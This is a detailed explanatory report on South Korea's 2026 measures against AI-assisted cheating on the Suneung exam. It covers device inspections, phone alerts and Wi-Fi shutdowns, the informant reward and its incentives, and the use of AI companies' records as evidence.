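Proctors had little time for these checks. If a room holds 24 candidates, each of its two proctors has 12 to inspect in half an hour, or two and a half minutes per candidate. In that time the proctor has to examine the glasses, sleeves and collar and put a sticker over every button. If all 12 candidates wear shirts with eight buttons, that is 96 stickers. Phones and other devices also had to be collected in the same half-hour. The time pressure may be why the authorities advised candidates not to wear clothes with buttons.

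The inspection was therefore wide-ranging but not thorough. It probably made smart glasses much riskier to use, because proctors could hold and examine each pair. It was less reliable at catching small, well-hidden items.

Staff would use metal detectors only on candidates who had aroused suspicion, after calling them to the site's exam office, so the detectors would not catch anyone whose behavior proctors had not already noticed. Choi explained that bags are full of metal objects such as lunch boxes and keys, which would keep setting off a detector, and that opening a bag or searching a person requires a legal basis.

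### Looking for the phone

Phones were arguably a better target than cameras, since the tax accountant's method and most smart glasses both depend on a phone. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, said separating candidates from their phones would be the top priority because the government could not cut off the mobile network.

As before, candidates had to hand in their devices before the first period. Staff would keep them, switched off, in the exam office until the end of the day. Bags had to stay in the corridor, far enough from the rooms to keep candidates away from the bags' contents but close enough for them to fetch a book during breaks. Han said keeping bags there would also make it easier to hear a phone ringing in one and to check for Wi-Fi signals.

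The ringing would come from the national disaster-warning system. South Korea sends three levels of emergency message to mobile phones. An interior ministry official explained that users can turn off the two lower levels but not the highest, so nearly every phone that is on will receive a highest-level message. The ministry planned to send one between 8:25 and 8:30, when candidates would be at their desks before the exam began. In a post on X later that day, Lee described alerts at irregular times before and during the exam, according to 凤凰网's *李在明：举报高考AI作弊者奖励1亿韩元* (2026).

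Han said officials had disagreed about using the system this way because everybody would get the message, not just candidates. Han decided that the exam was important enough to justify this, and that there was no realistic technical alternative for finding a hidden phone.

Unlike a search, the alert could reveal a phone in a bag without the proctor needing permission to open it. It could also check every room in the country at once without taking any of the proctors' time. But it could find only phones that were on, so a silent room could still contain phones. The irregular alerts that Lee described would have made it risky to use a phone at any point in the day, but they might also have caused noise during a paper.

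An alert can't distinguish a cheat from a forgetful candidate either, and the device rule applies to both. But the first alert came before the first period, so it might have reminded some honest candidates to hand in a forgotten phone while they still could.

### Wi-Fi, mobile data and the law on jamming

The Wi-Fi shutdown covered public networks within 100 metres of every test site. It was due to start at 6 p.m. on 18 November and last 24 hours (홍, 2026, *수능 D-1, 시험장 반경 100m 와이파이 전면 차단... AI 부정행위 막는다*), ending 15 minutes after the last paper. Yonhap's summary of the package, in The Korea Times' *Lee calls exam cheating 'grave crime,' proposes 100 million won reward* (2026), mentions Wi-Fi networks inside and near the sites.

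An employee of a telecoms company said that operators could do this simply by switching off the routers. But the same article, 안 (2026), in *[AI 커닝 파장] 이통사, 수능시험장 와이파이 차단할 듯⋯"LTE·5G는 차단 어려워*, noted that a phone can also go online through the mobile network, and that wearable devices can connect to a phone by Bluetooth. The shutdown did not affect either of these connections. Bae acknowledged that the government could not completely block people's personal Wi-Fi devices either, and said it would check connection records instead.

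The Wi-Fi shutdown was therefore one of the weaker measures. Few people who had prepared carefully to cheat would have depended on the school's connection. The shutdown may have been more useful to staff looking for suspicious signals, because it left fewer innocent ones to rule out.

A more drastic option was to jam mobile signals by broadcasting radio noise so that phones could not connect. Article 29 of the Radio Waves Act restricts jamming equipment to exceptional public-safety purposes, such as military and counter-terrorism operations, and an exam does not obviously qualify. Telecoms companies also warned that it would be hard to cut off a school without cutting off its neighbours.

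Bae said that blocking mobile signals was impossible with current technology. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a law that regulates signal-blocking equipment. The practical problem is blocking signals in 1,312 schools without also cutting off people nearby, who might then be unable to call an ambulance. Jamming would also have stopped the emergency alerts from reaching hidden phones, because the alerts need a working mobile network.

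Detection avoids these problems because it only requires listening for signals. On exam day, specialist supervisors recorded suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals. Han said on 20 November that the government would analyse these records and refer suspected cheating to the police, 김 reported.

Bluetooth can connect a pair of glasses to a phone in the same room, and the Wi-Fi shutdown didn't affect that link. But it also connects earphones, watches, keyboards and many other devices. A signal from a classroom during the mathematics paper would be worth investigating, while one from the edge of the school grounds might come from a neighbour's device. Even a strong signal from inside the room doesn't show who had the device or what they did with it. The logs are most useful if they help investigators find that out by leading them to a candidate, a device or another record.

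### The minister's admission and the criminal complaint

Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin told the National Assembly's education committee on 16 November that it would be difficult to catch every form of AI-assisted cheating. Park (2026) reports that he could not guarantee detection. A lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party said candidates might have to proctor one another.

The next day, a former Seoul city council member from the opposition People Power Party filed a criminal complaint accusing the minister of dereliction of duty. The former member argued in the complaint that Choi knew the limits of the monitoring system and deliberately took no action to address them, such as postponing the exam. The former member also said the government could prevent such cheating by putting radio detectors in exam rooms, according to The Korea Times' *Complaint filed against education minister for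 dereliction of duty over AI cheating* (2026).

The complaint's point about detectors was reasonable, and the government announced signal checks a few hours later, though with only one or two specialists per site. The accusation of a crime looks weak, because the minister had correctly said that detection would be imperfect, and his ministry was adding measures at the time. The day after the exam, Lee himself said that the usual methods no longer seemed able to stop this kind of cheating effectively.

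The ministry does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. Its closest response came that afternoon, when Vice Minister Choi addressed the opposite criticism, that the government was overreacting. She said the damage to society from an unfair Suneung would be worse than a disaster, so the ministry had to overreact.

### Candidates with ordinary glasses

Some candidates were worrying about their glasses well before the confession. On 7 November, 이 reported that candidates with thick plastic frames feared proctors would mistake the frames for smart glasses, and asked what would happen if someone took away the glasses they needed to see the exam paper.

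The fear was still there on exam day. One high-school student told Park he was anxious that his ordinary horn-rimmed glasses would draw suspicion. He had heard that other candidates were switching to metal frames.

Even a small error rate could affect many people. If half of the roughly 550,000 applicants wear glasses and proctors wrongly suspect one ordinary pair in a thousand, they would stop about 275 honest candidates in a single round of checks, and there was a check in every period. The agency that runs the tax accountant exam had found five cases involving smart glasses across its exams in 2026. Unless such cheating was far more common in the Suneung, most of the candidates stopped over their glasses would probably be innocent. This strengthens the case for doing the careful inspection before the first paper.

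Candidates also complained about how quickly the rules changed. Another student who wore horn-rimmed glasses told Park that he no longer knew what to pack after a week of changes, including a new rule allowing only graphite pencils and the advice about buttons. A third had avoided buttons on everything but his outerwear, but still doubted that the government had a real plan. Parents also questioned whether the measures were adequate and criticised the short notice, though some people acknowledged that the government was making an effort.

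A candidate can reasonably object to having to dress differently for an exam and also doubt that it will stop anyone determined to cheat. But addressing the second complaint with stricter checks would have meant even more new rules at short notice.

### The burden on proctors

The checks gave the teachers who supervise the exam a technical task on a long day that already ran to an exact timetable. They had to recognise products that many of them had perhaps never seen, and deal with the candidate or parent if they were wrong. In early November, teachers were already telling reporters that they found both difficult.

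A union of secondary-school teachers had launched a nationwide petition on 15 October, the day KICE published its instructions. The union argued that the Suneung placed too much of the work and risk on individual teachers. The confession increased both. A proctor who missed a camera might now be caught up in a national scandal, while one who questioned an honest candidate for too long could harm that candidate's result.

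Lee acknowledged the extra burden at the meeting on 17 November and asked officials to pay attention to the difficulties teachers face as proctors, Kim reported. The additional corridor staff took over some of the work outside the rooms, but the number of proctors in each room stayed at two. Han said officials had discussed raising it to four but worried that so many people watching would make candidates more nervous.

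## What is the 100 million won reward, and could it work?

On the night of 17 November, after the video meeting from Manila, President Lee wrote on X that the government planned to pay over 100 million won (about $75,000) for each confirmed report of cheating with advanced devices. That is roughly two years' pay for an average employee. The reward would rise with the number of cheats involved, 凤凰网 reported. Proctors can catch only what happens in front of them, so the government hoped the reward would bring in reports from people who knew more, such as a cheat's friends or accomplices.

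At this point the reward was only a plan. *이 대통령, 수능 부정행위 신고자에 ‘1억원’ 이상 포상 검토 지시* (지, 2026) describes Lee's message as an order to consider a reward of at least 100 million won. Officials worked out the terms over the following week, mostly after the exam.

### How the offer changed

The next evening, the prime minister's office changed the 100 million won from a minimum to a maximum, promising "up to" that amount for a report that proved correct, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] 정부, 내일 즉시 수능 부정행위 제보 '1억 포상금' 적용 추진*. Officials still had to write the rules, which they hoped to apply to the exam the next morning. On exam day, the government's figure was still "up to" 100 million won, according to 이데일리's *수능 끝나도 부정행위 추적…신고 포상금 최대 1억원* (2026).

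Lee corrected this on 21 November, writing that the reward was at least 100 million won per case, not at most, and that in principle the government would add to it for each person who cheated (이, 2026, *李 “수능 부정 신고 포상, 1건당 최소 1억…행위자 수만큼 가산*). Cheats who turned themselves in and named others would get a reduced punishment and still receive the full reward. Lee had already asked officials on 17 November to prepare leniency for people who reported joint cheating (김, 2026, *李 "수능 부정행위 포상금 '최소 1억'⋯가담자 수만큼 가산*).

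| Date | Source of the offer | Amount | Cheating covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | President Lee | Over 100 million won per case, more for several cheats | With advanced devices |
| 18 November | Prime minister's office | Up to 100 million won | Any confirmed cheating |
| 21 November | President Lee | At least 100 million won per case, more for several cheats | Any on the Suneung |
| 23 November | Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission | 100 million to 500 million won | Any on the Suneung |

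The offer also became broader as the amount changed. Lee's first post was about advanced devices, but the second referred simply to cheating on the Suneung. Taken literally, that includes writing after the bell, though the government presumably doesn't intend to pay 100 million won for a report of that. Proctors had been recording about 246 violations in an average year, and paying the reward for every one would cost about 24.6 billion won.

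### Who decides, and under what law

The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, a state body that handles corruption reports and protects whistleblowers, announced the detailed terms on 23 November. Exposing one cheat earns 100 million won, and each further cheat adds another 100 million, up to 500 million (about $375,000). The commission is taking reports from 20 November to 19 January, according to 이 (2026), *권익위, 수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 '최대 5억' 지급*. The Suneung results are due on 11 December, so anyone who becomes suspicious of a classmate's score will have more than a month to report it.

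The legal basis is the enforcement decree of the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act, which caps rewards at 500 million won. The commission's reward committee decides each payment, taking into account how many people the report exposed, what sanctions followed and how much the case affected society. 이데일리's *권익위에 ‘국가시험 부정행위 신고센터’…‘최대 5억’ 포상금 준다* (2026) reported these criteria on 24 November, along with a new centre at the commission for reports of cheating in state exams. The government said the centre was meant to catch people who use AI and advanced equipment, partly returning to the narrower wording of Lee's first post.

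The government used an existing law, so it didn't have to pass a new one. But the 100 million won minimum appears to be a policy promise rather than a figure in the decree, and it may conflict with the role of a committee that is supposed to weigh each case. If the committee thinks a report of a minor violation deserves 5 million won, it will have to overpay or break the president's promise.

Informants can report cheating through the commission's website, at its office or by letter. The commission promises to keep their identity secret, reverse any retaliation and protect them if they are in physical danger, according to *수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 최대 5억...“자수하며 공범 신고해도 전액 지급* (이, 2026). The commission's chair called the cheating a violation of the public interest, the legal category the whistleblower act covers.

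The education ministry has its own reporting centre. On 27 November, Acting Minister Choi Eun-ok promised at least 100 million won for confirmed reports made there too. It isn't clear whether those reports would also go through the commission's committee.

### What is still undefined

The standard for a "confirmed" case is only partly settled. According to *친구랑 짜고 2억씩 나누자”... 수능 포상금 5억에 SNS 뒤집혔다* (김, 2026), the authorities must finish their inquiry and take administrative or judicial action before the committee can approve a payment. Voiding a candidate's result is an administrative action and could happen fairly quickly, but a criminal conviction could take years, especially if the candidate appeals. The published terms don't make clear which of these an informant must wait for.

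They don't mention proctors either. Proctors are more likely than anyone else to see a hidden device, but finding one is already their job. If they qualify for the reward, the state could pay a teacher 100 million won for doing that job. A clear rule could exclude what proctors find on duty while still rewarding teachers who learn about cheating in some other way.

The terms also don't cover cases where several people report the same cheat. Before the exam, one candidate jokingly asked whether the first person in the room to report a hidden phone would get the money if an emergency alert made it ring. The government could pay the first informant, split the reward or pay everyone in full, and each rule would create a different incentive.

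The source of the money is also unclear. 박 (2026) reported in *국가시험 AI 커닝 대비 182억 증액..실효성 확보는 미지수* that the National Assembly had added about 18.2 billion won to next year's budget to deal with cheating in state qualification exams, but did not link the increase to rewards. By early December, the government had not announced any payment. The lack of an announcement doesn't count against the scheme yet, because even a good tip sent on 20 November would need an investigation, a sanction and a committee decision before a reward could be paid.

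### How the sum compares with other rewards

In South Korea, rewards for reporting tax evasion and corruption can already be much larger than the 500 million won maximum for reporting exam cheating. Under the rules in force in 2025, the National Tax Service paid informants 5 to 20 percent of the tax it recovered, up to 4 billion won. People who reported corruption could receive up to 3 billion won.

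But those payments depend on how much money the state recovers. At the top rate of 20 percent, a tax informant has to help recover 500 million won to earn 100 million. Exposing an exam cheat recovers no money, so the government had to set an amount itself, and it set a high minimum. An informant who exposes one student cheating with smart glasses would earn as much as one who exposes a business evading 500 million won in tax.

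Lee justified the amount by comparing exam cheating to corruption by public officials and saying it steals the lifelong efforts of hundreds of thousands of candidates. This is a reasonable argument about harm to trust in the exam, but one cheater does much less direct harm, mainly to the few candidates who lose a place.

### A ring of five

The best argument for the reward is that it gives everyone who knows about the cheating a reason to report it, even if they aren't honest themselves. Someone planning to cheat has to worry for two months that an accomplice, a former girlfriend or the person who sold the camera might turn them in for 100 million won.

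To illustrate the incentives with invented figures, suppose five candidates cheat together and each values a university place at 300 million won. The penalty for being caught is equivalent to losing 100 million won, or 50 million with leniency. A member who stays silent keeps the place unless someone else exposes the group. A member who confesses loses the place but collects 100 million won for each person named, assuming the confessor doesn't count towards the total.

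| Others named | Reward, million won | Net gain from confessing, million won | Risk of exposure above which confessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, leniency only | 0 | −50 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 250 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 350 | 0% |

With leniency alone, a member would confess only if exposure was almost certain. With the reward, a member of a ring of five who names the other four makes a net gain of 350 million won, which is more than the college place is worth. Confessing is then the better choice even if the others are certain to keep quiet. All five can work this out beforehand, which makes it hard for them to trust each other enough to start.

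The extra payment for each cheat accounts for most of the difference. If the reward were a flat 100 million won, a member of a five-person ring would gain by confessing only if the risk of exposure were above 62.5 percent, the same threshold as for someone with one partner.

The result also depends on members believing the government will pay. If they think they have only an even chance of getting the money, the expected gain from naming four people falls to 150 million won, and confessing is worthwhile only if the risk of exposure is above 37.5 percent. The government's switch from "at least" to "up to" and back did not help its credibility, nor does the lack of a clear standard for confirmation.

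### What research on informants has found

Research on other kinds of wrongdoing broadly supports this reasoning. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. In healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

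The leniency offer resembles a policy against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. In 1993 the United States guaranteed immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) analysed 20 years of American cases from before and after the change and found that the number of cartels discovered rose soon after it, then fell below its earlier level. This is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

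Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and colleagues (2012) avoided that problem in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* by creating cartels in a laboratory. Participants played competing firms that could agree on prices and risked a fine if they did. Leniency for those who reported the agreement reduced the number of cartels, but the surviving ones became more stable. When the researchers also paid a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. The players had much less to lose than a candidate facing prosecution, but the experiment suggests that a reward can add to the effect of leniency.

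The American programme gives immunity only to the first member to confess, so every member has a reason to hurry. The published Suneung terms contain no such rule. If the second and third members of a ring can also expect leniency and a reward, each risks less by waiting to see whether the police get close. Limiting the offer to the first person to confess would probably make it more effective and would also cost less.

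### A candidate who tells nobody

All of this research concerns wrongdoing that several people knew about. Someone who cheats with AI may have no accomplices, and a reward can't produce a tip if nobody else knows about the cheating.

Suppose 100 candidates cheat alone and ten of them each tell a friend or relative. A larger reward might persuade five of those ten confidants to report the cheating instead of two. No reward, however large, would expose the other 90 candidates. These numbers are invented too, and more cheats may tell someone, but the number who do still limits how many a reward can expose.

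The reward could bring in a few more tips from people who sell equipment specifically for cheating. Unlike a shop selling ordinary smart glasses, they may know what their buyers plan to do. But they may be reluctant to come forward, because the prime minister's office has promised to investigate anyone who knowingly sells devices for cheating. The leniency offer refers to joint cheats, and it is unclear whether that includes sellers.

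The offer also does little to persuade a lone cheat to confess. The offer's leniency and payment both depend on naming others, so a candidate with nobody to name gets neither. Ordinary criminal law already lets a court reduce the sentence of someone who surrenders voluntarily.

The reward makes it riskier for cheats to use accomplices, and AI has made accomplices less necessary. It may therefore push cheats towards working alone with AI, the method that worries the government most. It could still prevent some organised cheating, which could get many more dishonest candidates into university at once.

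### The reports so far

The education ministry's centre had received 306 reports by 25 November, according to figures that an opposition lawmaker obtained (김, 2026, *포상금 1억원 내걸자... 수능 부정행위 신고 일주일 만에 306건*). The largest group, 128 reports, concerned online posts that hinted at cheating, traded equipment or shared methods. Another 78 described suspected cheating. The rest were 44 general enquiries and suggestions, 29 complaints about proctors or the running of the exam, and 27 other messages.

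Only about a quarter of the reports were the kind of tip the reward was meant to produce. Many of the others pointed to material police could have found online. One good tip from an accomplice would be more useful than the other 305 reports combined, but the figures don't show how many of the 78 came from people with inside knowledge, or how many would have come in without the reward.

Insiders also have to trust the commission to protect them, and its recent record gives them some reason for doubt. People who had reported corruption or other wrongdoing made 13 requests for personal protection in 2021, 93 in 2025, and 108 in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, the commission exceeded the 90-day legal limit in 106 protection cases. 김 (2026) reports in *부패·공익신고자 신변보호 요청, 최근 9개월간 108건* that the slowest case took 942 days.

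The commission grants only about 6 percent of whistleblowers' requests for protection, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] 부패·공익신고 늘지만 보호 신청 인용은 6% 남짓…80%는 ‘종결’*. Some rejected requests may have been weak, but secrecy is particularly hard to guarantee in cheating cases, because a cheat who told only one friend will know who talked.

### False accusations and suspicion among classmates

Candidates started objecting within hours of Lee's first post. One wrote on an online forum that the reward made them more afraid of becoming the victim of a witch-hunt than interested in watching for cheats. Parents asked whether their children were going to the exam as candidates or proctors, and why people who should be concentrating on the questions had to catch cheats. 홍 (2026) collected these reactions in *영어듣기 중 재난문자 울리면 선착순 1억?”... 李 수능 대책에 수험생들 분노*.

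The main safeguard against false accusations is that the government pays only for confirmed cases, but this protects public money better than it protects the accused. An informant who sincerely suspects a classmate loses little by being wrong, while the classmate may face police questions and rumours at school. Even without a reward, people making accusations online after the tax accountant's confession treated high scores as evidence of cheating.

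There is less reason to worry about candidates watching each other during the exam. Nobody had to report anything on the spot, and the commission's reporting period began the next day. A candidate who spent the mathematics paper checking other candidates' glasses would probably lose marks for a very small chance of a reward. But Lee made the offer two days before the exam, when many candidates were already anxious.

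### Staged cases

Other critics thought people could exploit the reward to make money. Somebody on an online forum for candidates suggested that two students who didn't want to go to university could agree that one would cheat and the other would report it. After the maximum reward rose to 500 million won, somebody else proposed doing this with a friend the following year and taking 250 million each. 이데일리's *내년엔 나도 수능 볼까"…부정행위 신고 5억 포상금에 '술렁'* (2026) also reported criticism that the scheme could reward people for confessing.

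Most of these posts were jokes, and their arithmetic was wrong. Reporting one cheat normally brings 100 million won, so two friends splitting it would get 50 million each. They would need to report five cheats to reach the maximum. 김 replied that investigators and the reward committee would have to approve the claim, and that the cheat would risk a criminal conviction for obstruction of business.

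That is a good reason for most people not to try it, but the approval process is weaker protection than it sounds. The cheating in a staged case is real, so investigators would confirm the violation. To refuse the reward, they would also have to discover that the cheat and the informant had planned it together. An exam ban would hardly deter someone who doesn't want a university place, which leaves the criminal penalty as the main deterrent, and the leniency offer could reduce even that for a participant who confesses and names the others. An explicit rule against paying the reward to anyone who helped arrange the cheating to collect it would close much of this gap.

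### Whose job is it to catch cheats?

Some people also saw the sum as an admission of failure. 정 (2026), in *[데스크 칼럼] 수능 포상금 5억원, 정부 책임에 매겨진 '가격표'*, observed that the state was offering 500 million won to find exam cheats rather than slush funds or organised crime. The columnist argued that the state sets and supervises the Suneung itself, yet was relying on tips from the public to keep it fair. One online critic asked whether the policy treated every citizen as a potential criminal.

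The commission replied that cheating with smart glasses, tiny cameras and generative AI was unprecedented and serious enough to need a dramatic increase in rewards. Tax authorities also use informants while continuing their own audits, so paying for tips does not in itself mean the state has abandoned its duty. But tax informants often have access to accounts that an auditor hasn't seen. When a candidate cheats alone, there may be nobody with inside knowledge to report it, and the state has to find the evidence itself.

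## What were AI companies asked to do, and what can their records show?

An AI company may still have a copy of the exam questions its software answered, even if a candidate who cheats alone tells nobody. At the video meeting from Manila on 17 November, President Lee ordered officials to check every case of someone photographing a Suneung paper during exam hours and uploading it to an AI service, 임 reported. In his post on X that night, Lee said the government would ask AI companies for all their records of such requests and push for a law on the subject, according to 凤凰网.

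채 (2026), in *[수능 D-2] 정부 "그 기록까지 뒤져서 AI 커닝 끝까지 추적*, reported that officials planned to analyse these usage records together with phone companies' records and Wi-Fi connection records, because they had no way to block radio signals in the exam rooms.

Lee's order described a sweep of everybody's uploads to find cheats, but officials intended to investigate only individual suspects. 박은비 (2026), in *"시험장 빠져나가면 끝? AI 기록은 안 지워진다"…AI커닝 사후 추적 칼 빼든 정부*, reported that an investigation would begin only after a tip, a complaint or an analysis of the results had pointed to a particular person. A sweep could find cheats whom nobody suspects, but it is much harder to justify legally than a targeted investigation and catches many more innocent people.

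### What the companies promised

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said the government was relying on records because it was hard to ask global AI companies to alter a model or build a filter for South Korea alone. Records of what the services had processed would remain, he said, so the government could review them once it had identified a suspect. The companies had promised to cooperate actively when asked.

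Neither Bae nor the ruling party named the companies. A Democratic Party spokesperson said on 18 November that there were four large ones, and that people could assume they were the obvious four. 박은비 mentioned Google and OpenAI as examples of companies whose help the government wanted. 윤 (2026), in *부정행위 끝까지 추적… 입증 한계·AI 기업 협조가 변수*, discussed the records behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These three companies are reasonable guesses, but neither article confirms that they are among the four, and the fourth could be Microsoft, Meta or another company.

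Everything known about the companies' promise to cooperate comes from the minister and the ruling party. The government did not disclose what data the companies would provide or how. 윤 pointed out that agreeing to cooperate does not mean agreeing to hand over a particular user's conversations without legal process. If the companies promised only to answer valid legal requests, the promise adds little to what they would probably have done anyway.

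### Why China could switch the function off

China prevents some of these uploads from getting an answer. In 2026, Chinese AI companies agreed to block photo-based question solving at set times during the gaokao, the national college entrance exam, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses*. Several Chinese chatbots had already restricted such functions during the June 2025 exam.

The Chinese government has far more influence than South Korea's over the services its candidates use. Chinese companies run most of them and need official approval to offer a chatbot to the public, while the leading American chatbots are not officially available in China. South Korean officials would have to persuade foreign companies, for which the country is one market among many. The gaokao is also much bigger, with more than 13 million people registered in 2025, about 24 times the number who applied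 for the November 2026 Suneung.

박은비 called the Chinese approach impossible in South Korea, but Bae said only that it was hard to demand a special filter. AI companies can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, and they already offer different functions in different countries, so the main obstacle seems to be the government's lack of leverage rather than the engineering.

A block would also affect people who have nothing to do with the exam. A tourist could not photograph a menu to translate it, and a blind person could not ask a chatbot to read a letter aloud. But the Suneung's papers take up only six hours and 20 minutes of one day, and many people might accept a block that short, since South Korea already halts flights for the English listening test. A block for every state licensing exam would be far more disruptive, because those exams take place throughout the year.

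A narrower filter would refuse only questions that are on the exam. According to AI industry sources cited by 최 (2026), in *[AI 커닝 파장] 연이은 부정행위 AI업계도 '난감'..."커닝 차단 기능, 현실적으로 어려워*, services could compare uploads with the exam if its organisers supplied the questions, though the comparison would be less accurate when a photo showed only part of the paper. One source said that refusing everything that looked like an exam question would also stop ordinary studying, because the same questions can appear in workbooks.

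Sending the paper to several AI companies in advance would create new ways for it to leak. Sending each paper as the candidates opened it would be safer, but would leave the companies little time to get the filter working. After the exam the questions are public, so the companies can search their records without risking a leak.

### From an upload to a candidate

To get from an uploaded photo to a cheating candidate, investigators have to connect several pieces of evidence, and different organisations hold them.

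| What investigators must establish | Where the evidence is | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The upload matches the exam | AI company | Court warrant for the contents |
| Somebody sent it during the paper | AI company | Usually the same warrant |
| It came from a particular account | AI company | Legal request that meets the company's rules, or a warrant |
| A particular person used the account | AI and phone companies | Court permission for connection and location records |
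| That person used a device in the exam room | Test site, witnesses, the device | Search warrant to seize the device |

An AI company could start by comparing its stored uploads with the published exam papers. Police need a court warrant to see the contents of users' conversations, 박은비 noted. South Korean courts grant search warrants where there are grounds to suspect a crime and the material is connected to it. Police could get a warrant for a suspected candidate's account, but would struggle to justify one for everybody's uploads on exam day. Checking everybody's uploads therefore depended on the companies agreeing to search their own records. The government and the ruling party planned a law to make the companies hand over data, but it was not in force for the November 2026 exam.

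Lee had also warned that submitting answers obtained from AI could amount to obstruction of official duties or of business, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police can seek a warrant for the search if they suspect a crime, but the education ministry cannot obtain one by itself just because a candidate may have broken an exam rule.

The upload time is probably the most useful part of the record. If somebody uploaded a question from the Korean language paper at 9:10 a.m., it probably came from an exam room, because hardly anybody outside the exam had the paper then. But the time alone is not enough to identify which of the 1,312 test sites it came from.

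The account may be linked to an email address, a phone number or payment details. But if it belongs to a friend or relative, 윤 noted, the account records alone cannot identify the user. Phone records may not identify the user either, because the subscriber may not be the person holding the phone. They include details such as the time of a connection and the number at the other end, but not what someone asked an AI system.

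Under the Telecommunications Business Act, investigators can ask a phone company for a subscriber's name without a court order. They need a court's permission under the Protection of Communications Secrets Act to get connection and location records. Location records can be imprecise because a mobile mast can serve a whole neighbourhood. They can show that a phone was near a school, but not whether it was in an exam room, in a bag in the corridor or in a flat across the road.

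It is much easier to prove where the candidate was, because the test site has an attendance list and proctors check identities. If a candidate's account was in use at 9:10, while the candidate was taking the Korean paper, either the candidate was using a device or somebody else was using the account. Investigators still have to determine which, and the logs of radio signals from the test sites might help them.

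The best evidence may be the device itself, which could contain the photographs and the answers. Police can seize it in South Korea without waiting for a company abroad. They obtained a phone this way while investigating the top LEET scorer, who had denied cheating (최용락, 2026, *경찰, 리트 만점자 'AI커닝' 의혹 수사 박차…수능 시험지 이어 휴대전화 확보*). But the tax accountant's equipment was damaged, and another suspect might have thrown theirs away. In such cases, the AI company's records could be the best remaining evidence of what the person asked.

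Written working in the question papers can provide some support, though a lack of it proves little by itself. For the November 2025 exam, that check may no longer be possible. 박정민 (2026) reported in *'작년 수능 시험지 보호' 지침 내렸지만…野 정성국 "경기·광주 등 일부 폐기"* that three regional education offices had told an opposition lawmaker that some schools had already destroyed their papers, and that an official at one office estimated that 60 to 70 percent were gone. The usual one-year storage period had ended on 13 November 2026, two days before the tax accountant confessed. Schools that shredded their papers promptly were probably following the usual procedure.

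### When the records are abroad

A South Korean warrant may not be enough to get data that an American parent company controls. The local subsidiary may have no access to users' conversations, and a court in Seoul has limited power over the parent company. The parent company can comply voluntarily after checking the request against its own rules and American law. If it refuses, South Korean prosecutors may have to ask the American authorities for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, a process that can take months.

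The cooperation of overseas headquarters is one of the main things that will decide whether the government's warnings lead to prosecutions, as 박은비 observed. The companies' promise would be useful if they preserved the relevant records at once and answered South Korean warrants directly, but much less so if each request had to go through both governments.

### Why most matches could be innocent

Lee's phrase "during exam hours" could mean the time when candidates were taking a particular paper, or the whole day from 8:40 a.m. to 5:45 p.m. By 3:19 p.m., *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026) had reported the results of giving the Korean paper to AI models, while candidates still had their inquiry subjects to take. A search of the whole day's uploads for questions from the Korean paper would therefore find journalists testing chatbots, and probably also teachers, parents and curious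 members of the public.

This is why the exact time each paper became public matters. The Korean paper became public some time before 3:19. A search should stop at the point when a paper became public, or earlier if possible. It should also allow for candidates with disabilities who get extra time, because an upload made after the usual end of a paper could still come from one of their exam rooms.

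An example with invented numbers shows how much the upload time matters. Suppose 20 candidates photograph and upload the Korean paper between 8:40 and 10:00. Ten people with legitimate early access, such as staff preparing an analysis of the questions, do the same. The matching software also wrongly flags 50 other uploads from that period. After the paper becomes public, another 20,000 people upload it before the exam day ends.

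The 50 false matches could be pages from workbooks. The Suneung draws on study materials from EBS, the public educational broadcaster, so the same poem or extract can appear in a workbook and on the exam. A stricter search might count only uploads that match both the wording of a question and its answer choices. Suppose this removes 48 of the 50 false matches but also misses two of the cheats because their pictures are unclear.

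| Search | Cheats found | Innocent uploads found | Share that are cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam day | 20 | 20,060 | 0.1% |
| 8:40 to 10:00 only | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| 8:40 to 10:00, strict matches only | 18 | 12 | 60% |

Searching the whole day produces about a thousand innocent matches for every cheat. Limiting the search to the 80 minutes of the paper removes nearly all the innocent matches without losing any cheats. Even the strictest search returns 12 innocent uploads out of 30, which is far too many to void anyone's result on a match alone.

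The same record is much stronger evidence against someone investigators already had good reason to suspect. If the 60 innocent matches in the second search come from 60 different people among 20 million users, the chance that a randomly chosen innocent user has one is three in a million. If a friend reported a candidate and investigators then found a matching upload from the candidate's own account at 9:10, the match would be hard to explain as a coincidence. This supports the officials' approach of starting with a suspect, although that approach would not find a careful cheat whom nobody suspects.

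### What a search would miss

How much of a conversation remains depends on the company's retention policy and whether the user has deleted the chat. OpenAI has said that it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. If a company applied the same rule to an upload that a user deleted on exam day, the record could be gone by 19 December, eight days after the official results and a month before the deadline for reward-earning tips.

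Police can ask a company to preserve an account's data while they apply for a warrant, but they first have to know which account. The companies could instead preserve all uploads that match the exam, without giving them to anybody. This would stop the evidence from disappearing while investigators look for suspects, but it would require the companies to search every user's uploads. Anything users deleted at the time of the November 2025 exam probably no longer exists.

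The agreement with four companies also leaves out most of the world's AI services. These include Chinese services, according to 윤, who expected their records to be harder to obtain. Records from South Korean companies should be easier to obtain, even without an agreement, because police can serve warrants on them in South Korea.

Some AI models can run without an outside company. If a model runs on the candidate's own device, the phone company and AI services may have no record of the question. A model on a private computer elsewhere could leave a connection record with the phone company, but no AI company would have a record of the contents. In either case, investigators would need to find and examine the equipment.

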